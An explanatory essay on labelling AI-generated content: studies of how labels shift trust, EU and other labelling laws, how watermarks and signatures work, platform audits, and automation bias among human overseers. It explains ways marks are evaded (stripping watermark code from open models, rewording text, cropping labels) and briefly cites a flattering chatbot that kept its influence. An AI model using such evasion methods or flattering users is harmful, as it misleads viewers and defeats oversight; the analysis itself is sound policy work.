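In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, an experiment published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, an AI label lowered the credibility of correct information and raised that of misinformation. Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written them all in the style of the social network Weibo, four with correct information and four based on debunked rumours. Some posts had a red "Attention" notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated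 by AI".

The notice lowered the credibility of the correct posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The published interaction between the notice and the type of post implies that the notice raised the credibility of the false posts by 0.922 − 0.209 = 0.71 points. With the notice, the false posts were about as credible as the correct ones.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, so the label made false "facts" seem more reliable. The label should then have made true posts seem more reliable too. To explain why it didn't, they add that people also see AI as cold and may think it is bad at explaining things. But they measured only participants' general attitudes towards AI, so they can't show that either belief caused the result.

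The small number of posts is a bigger problem. There were only two false posts on each topic, and the effect varied greatly between topics. For food safety, the notice raised the credibility of misinformation by about 1.05 points among people with average attitudes towards AI, which implies a much smaller rise for disease prevention. A check for differences between individual posts found nothing significant, but the researchers acknowledge that eight posts are too few to detect such differences reliably. Every participant also saw a mixture of labelled and unlabelled posts. Without a group that saw no labels, it is hard to separate the notice's effect on ratings of the posts that carried it from its effect on ratings of the others.

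Other experiments that included both true and false content did not find this pattern. Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in false content, as did Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Their experiments aren't direct replications, because they used headlines and images instead of health advice, and their participants were American or European. Lin and Zhang think that more favourable attitudes towards AI in China could explain the difference. Researchers could test this by showing people in several countries the same, much larger set of posts.

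### Why would people trust unlabelled content more?

When a platform labels some items, people may assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. The resulting gain in credibility is called the *implied truth effect*. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first demonstrated it with fact-checkers' warnings. They asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were:

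| Headlines | No warnings in the feed | Warnings on half of the false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | n/a | 0.187 |
| False, without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The gain for headlines without a warning was about a third as large as the loss for those with one. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

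In a second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would share various headlines. When no headlines were stamped, they were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When three quarters of the false headlines had a large red "FALSE" stamp, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Overall, the stamps still reduced sharing of false headlines to about 21%. If the stamps had covered only a tenth of the false headlines and had the same effects, sharing would have risen to about 34%. People would probably trust unstamped headlines less, though, if they knew that stamps were rare.

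Some of this extra trust is rational. Suppose 40 out of 100 videos are AI-made, and a platform labels half of those. Of the 80 videos without a label, 20 are AI-made:

| | AI-made | Not AI-made | Chance of being AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| All videos | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Unlabelled videos | 20 | 60 | 25% |

A viewer should therefore trust an unlabelled video more than she would if the platform had no labels. But one in four unlabelled videos is still synthetic, so a missing label doesn't prove that a video is real.

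The calculation assumes that labels are equally likely to miss any AI-made video. They may be more likely to miss the harmful ones, because people who want to deceive viewers have a reason to avoid labels. Suppose 10 of the 40 AI-made videos are deceptive, and all 20 labels end up on the 30 harmless ones. Deceptive fakes then make up 10 of the 80 unlabelled videos, or 12.5%, compared with 10% of all 100 videos. An unlabelled video is therefore less likely to be AI-made than a video was before labelling, but slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake.

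AI-origin labels may have a similar effect to fact-checkers' warnings. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw a label on three of those six images. The labels reduced belief that the events in the labelled images had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The rise was significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI images. More trust in real photographs would be a benefit, but the researchers say their study was too small to show whether the effect differs between the two kinds of image.

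Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of AI labels on unlabelled headlines, but their result does not rule out a small one. In their second experiment, ratings rose by 0.04 points on the six-point scale, or 0.8% of its length, and the confidence interval extends to about 2%. Pennycook and colleagues found an effect of 1.1% of their scale, and Pawelczyk and colleagues found one of 1.9%.

Labels might also affect unlabelled content in two opposite ways. *It Works When It Works* reports a near-zero overall effect on unlabelled AI images and attributes it to two influences cancelling out: labels on some images implied that the others were authentic, but also made people more sceptical of images in general. Researchers can measure the total effect by assigning labels at random, but the separate influences are harder to measure because scepticism can't be assigned.

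One remedy is to label verified content too. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines, people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no headlines were stamped. They no longer had a reason to think an unstamped headline had passed a check.

### Do warnings make people distrust real footage?

Generic warnings can make people doubt genuine videos. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British adults five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of those whose set included a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real videos.

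Another 365 people learned beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, close to the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. That figure understates how many people noticed the deepfake, because it leaves out anyone who picked it along with a real video. Among those who chose just one video, 39.3% were right.

Still, 45% chose more than one video, so they called a real video fake. The wording "at least one" may have encouraged this. The unwarned groups did not answer the same question, so the experiment can't show how much distrust the warning added. A 2022 study by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, which Lewis and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. It found that a general warning about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve videos, whether real or fake. The generic warning in the bribery experiment also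 reduced the influence of a genuine recording.

A specific warning is less likely to cause this kind of distrust because viewers know which video to doubt. But they have to trust whoever issued the warning, since most of them can't check it by looking at the video.

### The liar's dividend

If people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The *liar's dividend* is the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence this way. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) credit the term to Chesney and Citron and report that, despite the media discussion, only one earlier series of studies had tested whether such lies benefit the liar.

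*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw real political scandals in text or video, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The researchers expected these false claims to help the politicians by making people unsure what was true and by rallying supporters against the media or political opponents.

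Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* reports that politicians who falsely claimed "fake news" kept more voters' support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked on voters of different parties, but less well when there was video evidence. This is reassuring about deepfakes, because the lie worked mainly against written reports, which people could dismiss long before AI could forge a video. Video may offer less protection against such lies as people learn how easy it is to fake convincingly.

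These experiments did not test labels, which could make the politician's lie easier or harder to believe. If a platform wrongly labels a genuine recording as AI-generated, the label would seem to independently support his claim that the recording is fake. If labels miss half of all AI videos, a missing label is only weak evidence against that claim. In the example with 100 videos, labelling 95% of the AI-made ones would leave 2 of them among 62 unlabelled videos, or about 3%. A politician's claim that an unlabelled video was fake would then be much less plausible, unless forgers could reliably avoid the labels.

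### Labels on human work

A false AI label reduces trust in human work about as much as a correct one reduces trust in AI work. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy and sharing ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group. Correct labels lowered the ratings of AI headlines by 0.17 points.

Viewers may have little chance of spotting a wrong label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people who looked at real and AI-generated faces with correct labels, wrong labels or no label. The responses they measured did not differ between real and AI-generated faces, and the researchers conclude that viewers had little basis for rejecting a wrong label. But wrongly labelled faces produced a stronger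 response than unlabelled faces, of a kind associated with re-evaluating an image. This suggests that people noticed some mismatches from clues in the faces.

People can also suspect AI without seeing a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. People who thought the image was AI-generated were less interested in the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower, by about 10 percentage points, even if the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some people may have suspected AI because they already disliked the outlet. Labels modestly reduced the penalty but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the image came from.

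A wrong label can also damage the creator's reputation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after complaints from users who thought it had wrongly flagged their images. The new label is less accusatory but also less informative. Of the 897 participants who saw labels in the researchers' survey, about 47% considered wrongly labelled human images and unlabelled AI images equally bad. About 34% thought missing labels were worse, and 17% thought wrong labels were worse.

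### When is a loss of trust a cost?

A label is meant to lower trust when people were relying on something untrue, such as the belief that a camera recorded the scene, even if the post's claim is true. Suppose a post accurately reports that a river has flooded a town and includes an AI-generated picture of the flood. A reader who saw only the caption would be 60% confident that the flood happened, and the picture raises her confidence to 80%. When a label reveals that the picture is synthetic, her confidence should return to 60%, because the picture was never evidence. If it falls to 50% instead, the label has wrongly reduced her trust in a true claim by a further 10 points.

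An experiment can therefore show how much of the lost belief is a mistake only if one group sees the caption alone. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had no such group, so some of the lost belief in true claims with AI images may have been justified. The loss of belief in Altay and Gilardi's headlines is harder to defend, because ChatGPT had written them from full news articles and the true ones came from mainstream outlets. But readers who didn't know this could reasonably doubt a headline if they had found AI-written news unreliable before.

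MediaPost's *IAB* (2026) reports that AI labels cut the share of people who click on an advertisement by a third. The IAB is the online advertising industry's trade body, and its members lose money when people click less. It accepts that loss where AI could mislead consumers, but argues that labelling harmless uses of AI punishes advertisers without protecting anyone.

The argument has some force for an advertisement in which AI only generated a decorative background. But a lost click doesn't necessarily mean that the label misled someone. Some people may have wrongly assumed that the product was fake, while others may prefer not to buy from companies that use AI in their advertising. The label gave the second group information they wanted, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

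## What can labelling laws and watermarks achieve?

Labelling laws can let far more people know which content AI made, and they can make that content easier to trace and filter. But they probably remove only a small part of its total influence. A label reduces that influence only if it appears on the screen and the viewer notices it and then discounts the content, and each of these steps often fails.

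### Who has to mark and who has to label?

The European Union's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. *Providers*, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless that is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark in most of the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. *Deployers*, the organisations and professionals that use these systems, must add visible labels, but only to deepfakes and to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

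The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. That deadline has passed, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so marking is now compulsory for old and new systems alike. The extension did not cover visible labels or chatbot notices. A large company that breaks any of these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

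In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count, and so can an AI image that makes a product look better than it is. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because nobody would take it for a real event.

European rules exempt AI-written text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. A label on a European news article may therefore suggest both that AI wrote it and that nobody checked the facts. But readers would have to know about the exemption to draw the second conclusion, and some publishers may label reviewed articles anyway.

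People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label what they make. Platforms that only pass on other people's content don't have to label it either. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but platforms that remove or ignore them aren't liable under the AI Act. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks such as election disinformation, and marks can help them do that.

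Hidden marks also inform only the people who look for them, and a viewer who suspects nothing has no reason to look. Article 50 requires providers to inform people by the time of their "first interaction or exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone opens a detection tool to check where a picture came from, rather than the moment when they first see it.

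### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, describes how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough. In July, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate for showing compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month, according to the Commission.

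The Code normally requires a file to carry both a watermark and metadata that the provider has signed and time-stamped. Tech Policy Press explains that no single technique is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough to meet the Act's requirements. But free-form text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) doesn't need one, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

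Providers who sign also have to offer a detection tool, normally free, and delete whatever people submit to it. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems. Until they do, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another.

The Commission offers three optional icons for visible labels, which read "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" and, in the basic version, just "AI". In tests in several European countries, people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when they included a word such as "modified". The Code also asks deployers to make the label part of the image or video where possible. Unlike metadata, the label then survives a screenshot, although someone could still crop it out. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* points out that using an icon doesn't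 prove that a company has complied with the law.

### How do other countries' rules differ?

China, India and California give platforms a larger role than the AI Act does. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden marks in metadata, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). Platforms must check uploads for hidden marks and add a notice when they find one.

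India's draft rules of October 2025 would have required a label to cover at least 10% of an image. The final rules, from February 2026, require a prominent label instead. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answers.

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks, provide a free detection tool and offer users a visible label. New York's much narrower law covers AI-generated performers in advertisements.

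| | Who has to mark or label content | What platforms have to do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers mark most output; deployers label deepfakes and some text | Nothing under the AI Act if they only pass content on |
| China | AI services add visible labels and hidden marks | Check uploads for marks and add notices |
| India | AI services label content and embed metadata | Large platforms ask uploaders and check their answers |
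| California | Large AI companies embed marks and offer visible labels | From January 2027, large platforms show users the provenance data they find |
| New York | Advertisers disclose synthetic performers | No equivalent duty |

This difference matters because viewers mostly see AI-generated content on platforms. Under the European rules, a file can be well marked and still appear on a platform without a label.

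### How do signatures and watermarks work?

A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a file since a particular company signed it. The company's software computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signature to the file. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public key and compute the hash again. If someone has edited the file without signing it again, the two hashes won't match. This makes a signature very hard to forge, but anyone can delete it along with the rest of the metadata.

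The generator watermarks a picture by slightly altering many pixels in a secret pattern that detection software can recognise. The pattern extends across the whole picture, so it can often survive cropping or compression. The watermark carries less information than metadata, and a determined person can damage it by heavily altering the picture.

Watermarking text is harder because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from several that would fit. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, differently each time, and the model slightly favours one half. Human writers, who don't know the key, use the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose the model uses it 60% of the time:

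| Length of text | Favoured tokens expected from a human | Favoured tokens expected with the watermark | Human texts that reach the watermarked number by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 800 tokens | 400 | 480 | Practically none |

The numbers help explain why the Code exempts very short text. Even if each post were 200 tokens long, a platform that ran this test on a million human-written posts would wrongly flag nearly 3,000. Rewriting a passage also removes the watermark, because the new words don't follow the secret pattern. The Code allows providers to restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and police.

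### Where do labels get lost?

Some content is never marked, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model, delete the watermarking code and generate as many pictures as they like. Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, but that won't stop someone who already intends to break the law. Well-known companies are more likely to comply. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its chatbot Claude.

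Even when content carries a mark, people can't always check it. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those. TikTok introduced a checking tool for all its users in November, but it covers only content made in the apps of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance (Chen, 2026, *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*).

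Platforms lose or ignore many of the marks that remain. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts containing AI-generated content (33%). *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit from September 2026, found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard marks, and commonly removed those marks afterwards. The two audits used different platforms and AI tools, so the higher figure doesn't by itself prove that labelling improved.

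Labels were rarer on sensitive topics, where they matter more. *Drowning in AI Slop* also collected 10,722 posts on risky or AI-related topics and had experts examine 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified on sensitive topics. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

Advertisers seem to do worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detection company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in eleven, as containing AI-generated media. Only two disclosed it. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it benefits from such findings, and its software may have flagged some genuine files. If it wrongly flagged 2% of roughly 34,000 genuine files, nearly 700 of the 3,379 would be mistakes, which would still leave about 2,700 AI-generated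 files with almost no disclosures. But the law doesn't require a label on every AI-generated background, so the finding doesn't show how many advertisers broke it.

Most platforms depend on the marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms look for signals that AI tools attach to content when they create it. Some, such as Pinterest, also use software that tries to recognise AI-generated images without a mark. When neither method works, the platform has to rely on the uploader. At the time of that study, Meta did not require users to label AI-generated images. But Instagram is now putting more responsibility on creators to label AI images and videos, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

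### How much influence would labels remove overall?

A rough calculation can combine the remaining steps. Suppose platforms label 50% of a set of deepfakes, roughly YouTube's score in Indicator's March 2026 audit. Suppose 42% of viewers notice the label, about the share of German readers who recalled that a nutrition text had named its author. Finally, suppose the label removes 63% of the video's influence on those who notice it, as the specific warning did for the fake bribe confession, where 37% remained. The share of total influence that the labels remove is then:

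0.50 × 0.42 × 0.63 ≈ 0.13

In this example, about 13% of the influence disappears. This is only an illustration, because the three numbers behind it come from a platform audit, an experiment with written text and an experiment with a video.

Doubling any one of the three numbers would double the result, so the most promising step is the one with the most room for improvement:

| Change | Total influence removed |
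|---|---|
| No change | 13% |
| Platforms label every deepfake | 26% |
| Every viewer notices the label | 32% |
| The label removes all influence on those who notice it | 21% |

In this example, noticing the label matters most, and it is also the easiest step to improve, at least technically. Nearly everyone in the chatbot experiment recalled a label shown on a card for at least ten seconds before the conversation. But few platforms would want to interrupt every video for ten seconds, and people would probably learn to ignore the card.

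The most important step, the label's effect on readers who notice it, is different for written arguments. An AI-origin label probably removed no more than 16% of the chatbot's influence. With the same rates of labelling and noticing, labels would remove at most about 3% of the influence overall (0.50 × 0.42 × 0.16). On that estimate, they would remove at most 16% even if platforms labelled everything and every reader noticed. A different kind of disclosure would help more than a larger icon.

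The 13% figure for deepfakes is probably too high. The 63% comes from a small group of people who read that the video was a deepfake, which is a stronger statement than "AI generated". In the larger hit-and-run experiments, specific warnings removed only about 21 to 40% of the influence, which would reduce the 13% to between 4 and 8%. If platforms label only 33% of deepfakes on sensitive topics, the original 13% falls to 9%.

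Multiplying averages also assumes that the steps are independent. If forgers avoid marks more often than other people, platforms will mostly label the less harmful videos. Viewers who notice labels may already be more sceptical, in which case the labels would reach the people who need them least.

On the other hand, 13% could be too low. The warning experiments measured the average effect on everyone in a group, including any participants who overlooked the warning, so multiplying that average by the share of people who notice the label counts some missed warnings twice. However, participants read those warnings on a separate screen, so they probably missed them less often than they would on social media.

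### What can labels do besides reducing influence?

People may have a right to know where content came from, even if knowing doesn't make it less persuasive. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, writes in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, especially when it can shape public debate. Someone who wants to read human journalists, or to talk to a person about an illness, can't act on that preference without a label. A label serves this purpose if people notice and understand it, whatever its effect on their opinions.

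Marks can also help investigators. If several fake videos of a candidate carry one company's watermark, investigators can ask that company whether it has records of who made them. The European marking rules are less useful for identifying the person directly, because they concern how content is made, not who makes it, and don't require providers to record a file's full history. Criminals can also choose a model that doesn't mark its output. But marks may still help with careless offenders and with companies that should have labelled their content.

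Labelling laws let authorities punish a company for using an unlabelled synthetic spokesperson without having to prove deception, which is harder because it might require showing what viewers believed. Authorities need to show that the spokesperson was AI-generated, that the advertisement had no visible label and that the law covered it.

Researchers need marks to find out how much AI-generated content people see, and which kinds spread. The Code requires providers to give researchers, journalists and fact-checkers free access to their detection tools, with no limit on volume. Counts made with these tools would be a minimum, since they would miss content from generators that don't mark their output. Researchers would also need to avoid mistaking improvements in marking or detection for growth in AI-generated content.

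Finally, platforms can use marks to filter content before anyone sees it. Pinterest has a "see fewer" setting for AI-generated images, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*. A user who turns it on doesn't have to notice a label or correct for anything, because the unwanted images mostly stay out of the feed.

As of October 2026, the music streaming service Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The label therefore matters mainly to listeners who look for such a track, since others are less likely to come across it.

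### The case for labelling laws

In its guidelines, the Commission says that the rules should reduce the risks of deception and manipulation and help people make informed decisions. The regulators' case therefore doesn't depend on labels neutralizing the influence of AI-generated content. A label that only reduces these risks may still be worth requiring, just as seat belts are worth requiring even though they don't prevent every death.

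Small reductions in influence can matter when an audience is large. Suppose 160,000 people watch a deepfake that would convince a quarter of them, or 40,000, without a label. A label that removed 13% of its influence would leave about 5,200 fewer people convinced. Once platforms have built a labelling system, labelling each further video costs almost nothing.

Labelling content by its origin also doesn't require anyone to decide whether it is true. A government with the power to decide which political claims were false could use that power to silence its critics. A company usually knows whether its own system generated a picture, so it can mark the picture before anyone sees it and apply the same rule to every political party.

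It is also too early to judge the European rules by the audits. Marking has been compulsory for older generators only since 2 December, and the deadline for making watermark detectors work together is still two months away. Several steps may improve at once, and their effects multiply. If platforms labelled 90% of deepfakes, 80% of viewers noticed the label, and it still removed 63% of the influence on those viewers, the share of influence removed overall would rise from 13% to 45%. More complete labelling would also make it harder for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

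These are good reasons to keep the laws, but the optimistic calculation applies only to fake evidence, such as a forged confession. Labelling more AI content won't make people discount arguments they find convincing. It would also reduce belief in more true claims, as labels did in the experiments with headlines and images. People who set out to deceive will keep using generators that don't mark their output.

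### Disclosing intent, limiting distribution and regulating conduct

For chatbots that try to persuade, the best-supported alternative is to disclose what the operator wants people to believe, which roughly halved one chatbot's influence. The European rules take a small step in this direction. Reed Smith reports that they require AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf, to disclose whom they represent as well as that they are AI. A resident who learns that an agent represents a property developer can guess why it is praising a building project, but the disclosure is much less informative if the agent represents a group with a vague name.

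A stronger law could require operators of political chatbots to publish their purpose and the relevant instructions. Somebody would have to check that the published instructions were the ones actually used. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can already request information from some AI companies and inspect them, under the amended Act described by the European Parliament and Council. But it would need similar access to the campaigns and consultancies that write the instructions. The law would also have to define persuasion so that it covered covert campaigns without covering every retail chatbot.

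Limiting distribution can reduce influence more than labelling because it doesn't depend on viewers noticing a label and then discounting what they have seen. Suppose a platform recognises the same 50% of deepfakes as before, but stops recommending them instead of labelling them, and this reduces their views by 80%. If influence is proportional to views, 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% of it disappears, compared with 13% for labels. The 80% is invented, and the calculation assumes that viewers don't see something equally misleading instead.

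Some platforms have started to limit recommendations of AI-generated content. Snapchat made wholly AI-generated videos ineligible for recommendation in its Spotlight feed from August 2026, and LinkedIn has introduced software that reduces recommendations of low-quality AI posts, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

Such limits make detection errors more serious. A photographer loses some trust when her work is wrongly labelled, but she can lose most of her audience if the platform wrongly stops recommending it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI-generated. Limits based only on AI origin would also hide accurate and useful AI-generated videos. Platforms could avoid some of this harm by restricting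 only deceptive synthetic content, but someone would have to judge what is deceptive, which takes longer.

Rules about conduct apply to what someone does with AI rather than to AI-generated content in general. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing label. A label would be almost useless here because the woman in a fake nude picture suffers humiliation and a loss of privacy even if every viewer knows that AI made it.

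Platforms can also target accounts' conduct. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reports that TikTok planned to test ways of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine. An account that publishes hundreds of invented medical stories is easier to recognise as a problem than any one of its videos. Removing the account also stops it from posting more videos, each of which would otherwise need its own label.

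Conduct rules work best when lawmakers can define the harm clearly, as with sexual images, fraud or impersonation. They are less suitable for a one-sided but legal argument about tax policy. Banning such arguments would restrict ordinary political speech, and limiting their distribution would require a platform to take sides. Disclosing who is behind the argument and what they want works better here because it leaves readers free to be persuaded.

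## Should human overseers see an AI output that has been flagged?

Human overseers should usually judge a case for themselves before they see an AI output that a monitor has flagged as suspect. The output can keep most of its influence even with a warning beside it, and professional training doesn't reliably remove the influence that remains. The exception is when most flagged outputs turn out to be right, because hiding them then withholds more good advice than bad.

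A radiologist may see an AI's estimate of cancer risk with a notice that it could be unreliable. A caseworker may get a flagged fraud score, and a content moderator a flagged recommendation to delete a post. A safety reviewer, who checks whether an AI system has behaved acceptably, may read the system's own explanation of what it did. Each of them has to reach an independent judgement on a question the AI has already answered, much as judges do after reading evidence they have to exclude.

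Human overseers have advantages over someone scrolling past a labelled video because they are responsible for the decision and can usually examine the underlying evidence. But a flag is less informative than a deepfake warning, because a flagged recommendation may still be correct, whereas a forged confession is worthless as evidence. Ignoring a flagged recommendation can therefore also be a mistake.

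### Automation bias and Article 14

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. Flags mainly help with errors of commission, since an AI that misses a problem may produce no output to flag.

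A reviewer can also be influenced without accepting the AI's answer. Suppose she would have put the chance of fraud at 20% on her own, but settles on 40% after seeing the AI's estimate of 90%. She may feel she has overruled the AI, even though it doubled her estimate. This is anchoring, which affected students' estimates even when researchers had warned them about it. A study that counts only how often people accept wrong answers will miss this effect.

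Accepting an answer is often less work than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

The same problem may exist in Catalonia, where prison officials use the RisCanvi system to predict which inmates will reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% doesn't show how many mistakes officials accept, because the system may be right about most low-risk inmates. But a second official has to approve any change to a rating, so it is easier to agree with the system.

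Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware of" automation bias, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These duties don't apply yet. The law firm VdA says they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

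Awareness is only the first of the four conditions for avoiding mental contamination. An overseer who knows about automation bias still has to work out how far a particular output has shifted her judgement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the law for focusing on providers, the companies that develop the systems, when design and context both contribute to the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital or welfare office using the system decides how many cases each person has to review in an hour.

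### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

Experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than beginners, but it can still mislead them. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, one of the studies in Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers assessed 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so these gaps may partly reflect the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones.

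*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper difference between early-stage and advanced trainees. Twenty trainee radiologists received written reports of fictional breast scans, with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees chose correctly about 90% of the time either way.

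The early-stage trainees were less confident in the wrong estimates (a median of 3 out of 5) than in the right ones (4), but their decisions still got much worse. Similarly, the flattering chatbot lost some of its users' trust but kept its influence on them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included readings of brain scans without AI, which give a no-exposure baseline. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a non-existent aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times, though the whole study had only nine readers.

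Other training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups made their own identification before seeing an AI's. The public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets. But the cadets weren't correspondingly more willing to switch when the AI was right.

Professionals can also do better at work than these experiments suggest. In a clinical trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. Their notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who received none, so there was no sign that they copied the chatbot. But this doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi,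 Koster and colleagues, 2021) cites a study with more direct evidence, in which staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline caught many of their risk tool's mistakes.

### Do warnings help reviewers?

Warnings about AI advice have had very different effects, even in experiments by the same researchers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The answer was visible in the picture, but an AI also made a recommendation, which was always wrong for one type of sample.

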